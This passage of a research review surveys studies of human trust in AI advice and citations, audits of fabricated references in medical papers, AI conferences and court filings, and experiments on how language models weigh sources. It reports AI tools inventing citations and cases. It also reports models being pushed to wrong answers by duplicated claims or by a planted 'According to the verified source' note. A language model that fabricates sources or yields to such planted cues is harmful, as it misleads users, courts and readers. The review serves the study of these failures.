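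A bonus for accurate work had no consistent effect. This is some evidence against the theory that people follow AI advice mainly because they have nothing at stake, though a bonus puts much less at stake than responsibility for a patient does. Attitudes to AI, which the researchers had surveyed a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They may have checked more carefully, but someone who distrusts every suggestion will also do well if enough of the suggestions are wrong.

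*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared people who used AI search with people who used an ordinary search engine. The 90 participants imagined that they ran a delivery service and chose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. The search engine returned links, while the AI tool, built on OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5, answered in sentences.

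On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI users took 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 for the others. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the AI tool often gave the wrong cargo space for one of the cars, a Toyota 4Runner. The task called for the space with the rear seats folded down, but the tool often gave the space with them up. On that pair, 93% of the people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

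All 51 AI users chose the car that the tool's answers supported. Thirty of them asked only one question. Of these, 23 got a wrong answer and chose wrongly, and seven got a right answer and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about the figures again. The AI users accepted every right answer and every wrong one, so in signal detection terms they showed no discrimination between the two. They rated the tool about as reliable as the other participants rated the search engine.

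Relying on the tool may have been reasonable. If one comparison in ten were like the one with the 4Runner, people using the AI tool would be right about 90.5% of the time and people using the search engine about 92.4%. Many shoppers would accept slightly lower accuracy to finish in half the time, but a doctor choosing a dose should not, nor should anyone who has no idea how often the tool is wrong.

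In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to show users which figures to check. They switched to an older model, GPT-3, because it gave access to the probability of each piece of its output. One group saw figures with a probability of 50% or less in red, a second group also saw the remaining figures in green, and a third saw no colours.

| Colours shown | Chose correctly when the tool tended to err |
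|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The colours mostly made people ask again when the answer was wrong. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 followed up on a wrong answer, compared with 5 of 24 on a right one. The colours therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which a general warning about AI would not necessarily do.

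However, the experiment's design favoured the colours. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair, so red figures tended to be wrong and asking again usually produced the right ones. A real system can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and may repeat the mistake when asked again. Even under these favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

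### Citations and stated trust

Chatbots now commonly list sources as another aid to checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own. Its short answers came with no citations, one citation or five, depending on the group. Some people got relevant citations, which a search engine had found for the answer, and others got random ones left over from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a small number, and its web address appeared only when someone hovered over it.

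On a scale from 1 to 10, people's trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was too small to distinguish from chance. Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, or roughly 4.5% of the scale's range, close to the 5% that an irrelevant equation added to ratings of research abstracts in Eriksson's study.

According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the paper's regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Given the number and spread of the ratings, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.13. The paper's tests also treat ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

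A better argument that random citations work is that they looked identical to relevant ones until someone moved the mouse over them, which participants did for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%). For the other answers, random and relevant citations should have the same effect, so the gap between the two groups is probably mostly due to chance.

People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues expected this because they see trust as a willingness to go without checking, so the people who check an answer are those who doubt it. But people could also have checked first and then become doubtful. Checking meant only seeing a web address, since nobody had to open the page. People who had come across a random citation did not trust the chatbot less on later questions.

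*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, taxes and vaccines, with the wording taken from Google's AI search summaries. Those who saw reference links trusted the answers only 0.09 points more on a seven-point scale, and were slightly more willing to share the answers.

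Li and Aral tested answers with bad references by replacing one link and leaving the others intact. Trust was 0.02 points lower than with all the links intact, a difference that could easily be chance. This shows that people overlook one bad link among several good ones. Li and Aral conclude more broadly that links raise trust even when they are invented or broken, but their experiment does not show how people would react if every link were false.

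A better example was Google's own mistaken answer on how governments fight inflation. It included raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and one of its references was about fighting deflation. Adding the links raised trust in this answer too, even though the title of that reference pointed to the mistake.

People whose answers included links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more often, but the extra time did not help them spot the bad links. Li and Aral found no sign that a bad link lowered trust even in the first answer each person read, where people spent the most time.

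### Citations and decisions

Higher trust in an answer is a problem only when the answer is wrong or the reader has no good reason to trust it. Ding and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and an answer can be correct even if its citation is random. Neither they nor Li and Aral asked participants to use the answers, only to rate them or say whether they would share them.

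In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each had to choose between two possible answers to eight questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. Some suggestions came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were usually accurate. Participants could open the links but were not allowed to search the web themselves.

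The table adds d′, which is approximate here because the agreement rates pool different people and questions.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

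In the first column, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a trial run got right, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Many people would therefore have given the wrong answer anyway, so their agreement was not always due to Theta.

Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Explanations increased agreement with both, so they mainly made people more accepting. Sources improved accuracy modestly, from 44.5% for people who saw only an answer to 52.6% for those who also saw sources. Someone who agreed with Theta every time would have scored 50%.

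The last row of the table shows that this does not contradict the two studies of trust. Even when Theta was wrong, people who saw sources were more confident in their decisions and rated its answers as better justified. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have found what Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral found. They also recorded decisions, which showed that people became somewhat more accurate as well as more confident.

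Both can happen because people use sources in different ways. For many, a link is just a sign that someone could check the answer, while a minority actually open it. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 did so every time they had the chance. The following figures are for questions on which Theta was wrong:

| | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No sources shown | 19.5% |
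| Sources shown, none opened | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 37.0% |

The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference between the last two rows may not be entirely due to what they read. Even after opening a source, people gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. Explanations may give readers less reason to check sources. People opened sources slightly less often when an explanation was included, though that difference could be chance.

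The quality of the sources matters too. Kim and colleagues used real pages that could show a reader that Theta was wrong. An invented source contains no such evidence, and it looks the same as a real one to a reader who never clicks. A reader who tries to open it may discover that it does not exist. In a preliminary study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and one became less confident after finding that some links did not open or were irrelevant.

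Invented citations have appeared in court filings and scientific papers, but none of these experiments tested how people decide when a wrong answer cites invented sources. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that readers would still feel more confident, but that most of the improvement in their decisions would disappear.

### Rejecting advice that is right

People can also trust AI too little. When Theta gave a correct answer without an explanation or sources, participants went against it in about a third of their decisions. Twenty-nine people said they had rejected answers because there were no sources, and 28 said the same about missing explanations. These readers were also relying on surface cues, since they held a lack of sources against right answers as well as wrong ones.

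The questions in that experiment were unusually hard, and the right answers often seemed implausible. In the preliminary study, participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

Labelling an answer as AI-written may make people less willing to share it, but there is little evidence that it makes them trust it less. Li and Aral showed two groups the same text, labelled as an AI answer for one and as an ordinary Google result for the other. The group that believed AI had written it trusted it only 0.04 points less on the seven-point scale. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled participants between the groups at random, about 27% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could be due to chance. The AI group was less willing to share the text by 0.14 points, and shuffling rarely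 produced a gap that large.

Beck and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake became reluctant to use it, even when it did better than humans overall. That reluctance can leave errors uncorrected. In the pathology study, if the experts had refused to change their minds, they would have avoided 38 mistakes but missed 29 corrections. With a slightly better system, refusing would have left them with more mistakes overall.

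Lower trust is therefore not in itself a sign of success. Li and Aral also tried colouring parts of the AI answers to show how well web pages supported them. This lowered trust by 0.16 points, but that number alone does not show whether people got better at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones. Spatharioti and colleagues used similar colours and recorded people's decisions. With the colours, accuracy at least doubled on the comparison where the tool tended to be wrong and stayed about the same on the easy ones.

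## Do courts, journals and reference databases catch invented sources?

A search can usually settle whether an article or a court case exists, while the soundness of advice can be hard to establish. Language models sometimes produce fabricated references, which are citations to works, cases or laws that do not exist, and people have copied these into court filings and scientific papers. These documents have tested whether judges, editors and reviewers check sources, and other people can check the results afterwards. The test covers only one kind of error, because whether a reference exists does not establish whether the statement it supports is true.

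### Invented references in medical journals

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million open-access articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2026. Their software verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

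*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes how the audit worked. The software looked up each reference by its DOI (a permanent number that publishers assign to an article) or PubMed number and compared the record it found with the details in the reference. If they did not match, it searched for the title in large databases such as Google Scholar. A language model helped filter out harmless discrepancies, and the researchers checked results by hand.

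Only about one reference in 24,000 in PubMed-indexed papers from January 2023 to February 2026 was fabricated, but the rate is rising fast. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. One article had 18 fake references out of 30. Some of the invented works had already appeared in other articles and in systematic reviews, the summaries of evidence that inform medical care.

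At the time of the audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected articles and had taken no action on the other 98.4%. Many of the articles were recent, and the publishers may not have known about the fakes. Still, the figures suggest that people seldom find and correct an invented reference once it is in print.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that the same team's second study looked beyond medicine, at 21.6 million citations in 500,000 papers from science, engineering and computing. The share of papers containing a fake reference rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first three months of 2026.

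### Why the estimates differ

Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 papers on PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN were hallucinated, meaning that language models made them up. Badalova and Mayr explain that Zhao's team searched for the title of each reference and counted those they could not find. Many real works also fail such a search, because the databases are incomplete or the software misreads the title. The team therefore measured what share of references failed before language models came into wide use, and attributed any later increase to hallucination. For example, if 5% of references had failed in 2021 and 5.3% in 2025, they would have estimated that 0.3% of the 2025 references were hallucinated.

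Coverage explains part of the gap between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues put the 2025 rate at 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law, but at 0.27% in PubMed Central. Method matters more, because the two estimates differ about thirtyfold even for PubMed Central in 2025. The 0.27% rate is about one reference in 370, while the *Lancet* audit's figures work out at roughly one in 12,000, if papers that year had about as many references as the average.

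The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. The audit started with 125.6 million references and skipped about 28 million that had no identifying number. An invented work has no number of its own, so many fakes may have been among those skipped. Practical Neurology, a magazine for neurologists, reports that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fake but not how many fakes it had missed.

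The estimate by Zhao and colleagues includes fakes without a number, but it does not identify which references are fake. It would also rise if authors began citing more web pages and software, which are hard to find in a database of articles. Neither study proves that AI caused any particular fake. The *Lancet* team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers, as possible causes.

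Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report on a smaller check that relied more on people. *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Software picked out the 100 most suspicious, and the journalists looked up their references. They found that 65 had at least one invalid reference and 22 cited only genuine works. They could not settle the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English. Even without those 13, the publications with invalid references made up about 1.6% of the sample, roughly seven times the share of papers that the *Lancet* audit found for 2025.

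A reference that looks fake can be the result of a database error. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references from computing-education papers where the reference's author list seemed wrong. The most common explanation, in 229 cases, was that the publisher's database had garbled a reference that was correct in the paper. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches failed to find it and it contained something provably false, such as an impossible page range. They found 3 such references at the field's main American conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

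### Papers by AI researchers

Expert reviewers at the AI conference NeurIPS let through papers with fabricated citations in 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 such citations, which the detection company GPTZero had found in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper, so between 159 and 265 reviews failed to stop them.

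In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers at three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). They used software to flag titles it could not match, then checked by hand the 2,950 papers that contained them. They confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025. These numbers are minimums, because the search focused on references to arXiv and the conferences' own archive, and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Badalova and Mayr report that in 2026 the organisers of ACL checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent works in more than 100.

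| Papers | Share with a fabricated reference | Method |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central, 2025 | 0.2% | Software check of references with a DOI or PubMed number |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% | Software, then a check by hand |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% | Check by hand of the 100 most suspicious publications |
| Computing-education conference, 2026 | 2.3% | Check by hand with a strict definition |
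| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 2.6% | Title matching, then a check by hand |

### Did the reviewers look?

A reviewer may pass an invented reference because they looked it up and were misled, or because they never looked it up. Counts of invented references that were passed don't distinguish between these cases, but the remedies differ. A better place to look would help reviewers who were misled, but the others first need a reason or a rule to look.

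Ansari favours the idea that the fake citations mislead people who check them. Some include a working link to a real but unrelated paper, and a reviewer who clicks it may stop checking there. Ansari counted a misleading link or number as the main feature of four citations and a secondary feature of 29. However, he classified all the citations himself and had no record of what the reviewers did.

Several of the fake citations suggest that nobody checked them. One lists its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another lists "John Smith and Jane Doe". Of the 100 fakes, 66 were entirely invented, so a search for the title would probably have raised suspicion at once. These examples better fit Ansari's more modest conclusion that peer review does not include effective checks of citations.

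Reviewers also have little opportunity to check references. Sakai and colleagues write that reviewers must often judge several papers on unfamiliar topics in a short time and may be penalized if they are late. The typical paper in their study had 39 references, and in about two-thirds of the affected papers, the software had flagged only one or two.

Checking references does catch invented sources, at least the cruder ones. Alison Johnston, a lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match known works, then looks those up herself. She did not do this before 2025.

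Journals as a whole may stop more fakes than the audits suggest. Grounded AI says its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. If the two sets of papers were otherwise alike, publishers would be keeping out about nine in ten problem citations. But the company sells this software, the submissions came from its pilot programmes, and journals may have rejected many of the papers for other reasons.

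Sakai and colleagues found a smaller difference between submitted and accepted papers at the language-technology conferences. In 2025, their software flagged 24% to 30% of the submissions that authors had made public, depending on the round, and 18% of accepted papers. They too point out that weak papers may have been rejected for other reasons. Most flags were also false alarms, as only a tenth of the flagged accepted papers turned out to contain an invented source.

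Journal editors, like authors, can cite sources that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial that the editors of a higher-education journal co-wrote. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors.

### Who catches invented cases in court

Court filings, unlike journal submissions, go to an opponent who reads them. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case against an airline. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000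 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, lists court decisions from around the world in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. He occasionally also includes cases in which AI use remained unproven. His list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to the technology vendor Vaquill (2026), 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. It grew by about five cases a day, close to the five or six a day that Charlotin described in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (December 2025).

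Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn counted 160 such cases in Charlotin's American data and 114 in which a lawyer was responsible (*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). About 90% of the law firms involved had 25 or fewer lawyers, and half were one-person practices. Pfefferkorn did not know how many filings firms of each size make, so these figures do not show that small firms are more careless.

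In Canada, people without a lawyer account for 83% of known cases involving invented sources, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, Marie-Anne Paquette, has observed that their filings are now better written but contain more fictitious references, which makes polished writing a weaker sign of reliability in court too.

Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often spot the invented cases, though sometimes judges do. In one Texas case, the only real decision cited in a lawyer's brief was one the other side had supplied. Opposing lawyers have an incentive to check citations that journal reviewers lack, because a fake citation discredits their opponent and they can now ask for compensation for the time they spent exposing it. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay the other side's lawyers $59,500.

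Penalties for citing invented sources vary. In April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, but in December an Oregon court fined a lawyer $15,500. Canadian courts have been milder. According to Droit-inc, 42% of cases there ended with a warning and 35% with no recorded sanction.

### Why the court list gives no detection rate

Calculating what share of invented cases the courts catch requires knowing how many they miss. The 2,184 cases on Charlotin's list could be 90% of about 2,400 or 10% of about 22,000. The list's growth can't be used to estimate the share either, because it could come from more fakes, more careful judges and opponents, or both. The list probably also omits some detected cases, since a judge can deal with a bad citation without writing about it.

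The journal audits have the opposite gap, because they count the fake citations that got through but not those that editors stopped. To measure the detection rate in courts or journals, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings or submissions, then see which fakes the court or journal had noticed.

Detected errors are also unlikely to be typical of all errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives a commercial analysis of 3,609 errors from Charlotin's American data, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions may be more common than this suggests, because a quick search can expose an invented case, but detecting a misdescription requires reading the real opinion.

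### When the judge's order contains the fakes

Courts themselves have also issued documents that cite invented sources. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order by a federal judge in Mississippi against a state law that restricts teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. The order got the parties wrong, cited an appeal decision that does not exist, quoted made-up passages of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people.

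The district court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have gone on the record. It called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected its legal reasoning. In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the region rejected this explanation, cancelled the preliminary injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge.

Lateral reading would not have exposed the problems in the order, because a real federal court had issued it. Readers had to check the contents, for instance by looking up the cited decision or comparing the quotations with the law. The court was answerable for its text, but the appeal held it to account only after the order had come out. In a similar incident, an Oklahoma state judge has admitted using ChatGPT to research an order that cited two non-existent cases.

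### How legal databases handle fake cases

Databases copy published rulings and papers, add links and present them to later readers. Judge Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his *Mata* ruling, with a watermark warning against citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, the two major American legal databases, first added the opinion's full text and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. The systems apparently treated anything in the format of a citation as a citation. Within days, both companies removed the text, added disclaimers and showed the opinion only as a picture.

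Both databases now put a warning above opinions that discuss invented cases, and they leave the fake citations without links. They have still occasionally linked a fake to the real case with the same citation, an error that Lexis is changing its system to prevent. The UNC Law Library counted the opinions with warnings in early June 2026 and gave Charlotin's American total for comparison:

| | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
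|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis, opinions with a warning | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw, opinions with a warning | 645 | 152 | 797 |
| Charlotin's list, United States | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |

The warnings do not show that the databases can detect fakes on their own, because most of these opinions concern discipline for the false citations, which a court had already identified. But once someone has identified a fake, the databases seem able to keep it from spreading. Other courts have cited the *Mata* ruling more than 260 times, while only one has cited *Varghese*, as an example in a decision to discipline a lawyer. The case's notoriety must have helped.

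### How Google Scholar handles papers nobody wrote

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognise the cited paper as his own. Naddaf and Quill report that its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. However, the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to his preprint.

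Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the dental paper's authors said they had used ChatGPT to help find references and had checked them all, but that this one had slipped in during drafting.

Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, listed as a 2024 ACL publication and supposedly about ways to make language models ignore their safety rules. They found no such paper by the listed authors at that conference and no similar title elsewhere, yet at least two papers cite it. If the entry came from someone's reference list, the false citation created what looks like independent evidence that the paper exists.

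Such an entry could mislead even a conscientious reviewer who looks up the title. It could also lead an audit to count an invented work as real, because both the *Lancet* team and Zhao and colleagues used Google Scholar to decide whether a work existed. The *Lancet* team wants indexing services to add information to their records to help users judge whether references are valid, much as the legal databases now do with their warnings.

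Corrections do not always stop a fake from spreading. One of the invented NeurIPS references, to a supposed 2022 paper on 3D scene mapping, had already appeared in the first version of a medical imaging preprint. The preprint's authors removed it from later versions. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the reference from the first version and reproduced it, though the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it by hand.

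## Do language models weigh a document's source, style or content?

An editor can search for a doubtful reference, but a language model that answers from supplied documents often has only those documents and its training. Researchers test such models much as psychologists test readers, by changing one feature of the documents, such as the source's name, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Web passages without their sources

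Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave five models contradictory passages from the web. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on which people disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the researchers searched Google for pages supporting each answer. Two language models classified each page's position, and the researchers kept only the pages on which the two agreed. From each page they took the passage that best matched the question. The version of the dataset for Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat contains 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

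The model received one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had to answer using only these two. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing passages. They ran every pairing in both orders because order can affect the answer.

Passages that closely matched the question had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4. Readability made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the "yes" passages, and compared these edits with a trivial one, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did no better than the trivial edit, and some style edits did worse. Adding an opening sentence that identified the question the text was about raised the win rate substantially.

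Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied heavily on a passage's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that matter to people. No human readers judged these passages, so the comparison with people rests on earlier research. Relevance is a sensible criterion up to a point, since a passage that directly addresses a question is often better evidence on it. But adding a sentence that only repeated the question also made passages more convincing to the models, even though it added no evidence.

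The experiment can't show whether the models favoured the better-founded passage, because the questions have no agreed answers. It also can't show whether they would have favoured a health agency over a blog, because the researchers left out web addresses, dates and page headings. The models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5, WizardLM v1.2, GPT-4 and Claude v1 Instant) are now several generations old.

### Invented agencies and anonymous accounts

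*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether language models weigh a document's source. It used 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. One table might be attributed to the civil registry of an invented town and the other to a social media account called @GrantedMortal7505.

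The models could not know the answer from training, both versions were about equally plausible, and the tables removed differences in writing style. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose an answer before and after they added the sources. If the probability of one birth date rises from 50% to 60% when the registry's name appears above it, the preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. They averaged this preference over all pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

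All 13 models favoured information with any source over information marked "No source available". Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over named people and social media accounts, and government ranked first overall. Newspapers did better when they had a larger circulation, and social media accounts did better when they had more followers. A person's academic title, age and gender had little effect.

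Nothing in the input could settle the question, so the best answer was arguably that it couldn't be answered. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two versions most of the time, and the same ranking of sources appeared in 11 of the 13 models.

Asking a model which source is more credible is a poor substitute for testing which one it favours in its answers. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models named one source as more credible but favoured the other when they answered questions. Similarly, Wan and colleagues had found that their models' ratings of a passage had little to do with how often the models' answers agreed with it.

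### Saying it twice

The preference for government agencies was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against the same false or true detail from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One table naming two accounts | 6 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 34 points | Social media |
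| Two identical tables from one account | 30 points | Social media |

The models' answers hardly changed when a second account backed the claim, but changed a great deal when the table appeared twice. A careful reader would do almost the opposite, because a second account adds some evidence, at least if neither account was copied from the other, while repeating the table adds none. People are also swayed by repetition, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

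Someone could therefore outweigh an official page by publishing the same claim several times. Deleting exact duplicates would solve the problem in this experiment, but copies on the web may be paraphrased, and some repeated claims come from independent sources.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better, though the researchers tried it on only one model, Google's small Gemma 3 4B. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. This training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, cut the effect of repetition from 46 points to 10 when a government agency and an unnamed source disagreed. The agency's normal advantage also shrank, from 30 points to 22. The training makes answers more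 consistent, but an answer based on the agency's figures will still be wrong if those figures are wrong.

### "According to the verified source"

Models have often already learned something about the question in training. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with and without a note saying "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. The flip rate counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the note, which excludes mistakes it would have made anyway.

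| Model | Wrong answers without the note | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

A model's accuracy does little to stop the note from changing its answers. Grok got more than nine in ten questions right without the note but abandoned most of those answers after seeing it. Gemini hardly ever abandoned a correct answer. The researchers' software could classify only 77% of Gemini's replies, but that share was the same with and without the note, so the unclassified replies probably don't explain Gemini's result.

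The wording of the note also mattered. In all five models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, a note with a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and one citing a "verified" source changed the most, although both named the same wrong answer.

Kumar and Chopra also had the user endorse the wrong answer by saying "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The source note raised Grok's share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the source note added 34.5 points, and the user's claim, if anything, reduced errors. AI companies train models not to agree with users just to please them, but these results suggest that this training doesn't make models sceptical of documents. The contrast was weaker in some open models, and OLMo-2 reacted about equally to both. "Verified" is a stronger word than "pretty sure", so part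 of the difference may come from how confident the two claims sound.

Experiments inside the models support the distinction. The researchers recorded the numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt, and took the average difference between prompts with and without a wrong source note. Subtracting this difference while the model worked on new questions reduced agreement with wrong source notes by 64 to 78 points in three open models. Subtracting the corresponding difference for wrong user claims reduced it by at most 11 points.

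A similar intervention could in principle make models less gullible. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, it cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong notes from 43% to 5%, but GPT-OSS's agreement only from 60% to 44%. They did not test whether the altered models still benefited from correct notes, so the hit rate (H) may have fallen along with the false-alarm rate (F).

### What the model already knows

A misleading source may be less likely to change a model's answer when the model also answers related questions well. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on facts that each model had given correctly in all 30 attempts. They also checked how well the model answered questions related to each fact. If the fact was that a certain mathematician was vice-president of a society in 2012, the related questions might cover his career. The researchers then supplied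 a text that pointed to a wrong answer and varied the authority of its source.

Texts with more authoritative sources lowered models' accuracy more, especially on facts where the models had little related knowledge. Qwen2.5's accuracy, for example, fell to 79% on the third of facts where its related knowledge was weakest and to 87% on the third where it was strongest. The two groups had looked equally secure by the usual measure of confidence, which is whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

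Prompting models to reason before answering did not reliably help. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 to reason step by step, its accuracy against misleading sources fell from 85% to 66% even on the facts it had learned best. Asking models to reconsider their first answer worked better for three of the four, but not for Qwen2.5.

### Citations for true and false claims

All the notes behind the flip rates were wrong, so those rates can't show how models treat a source that is right. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) describes *AuthorityBench*, which includes both true and false claims. It attaches real or fabricated citations to 110,282 claims from science, law, medicine and general knowledge, for a total of 220,564 prompts. Each citation consists of an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. The models also saw the claims without citations.

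Three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini) answered the full set. Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 answered a balanced sample of about 15,000. Another model, given each claim's truth label, judged whether each reply was a hallucination. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on 1,500 replies, though model judges have weaknesses.

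The main result is surprising. Attaching a fabricated citation to a true claim made every model more likely to get it wrong:

| Model | Increase in errors on true claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
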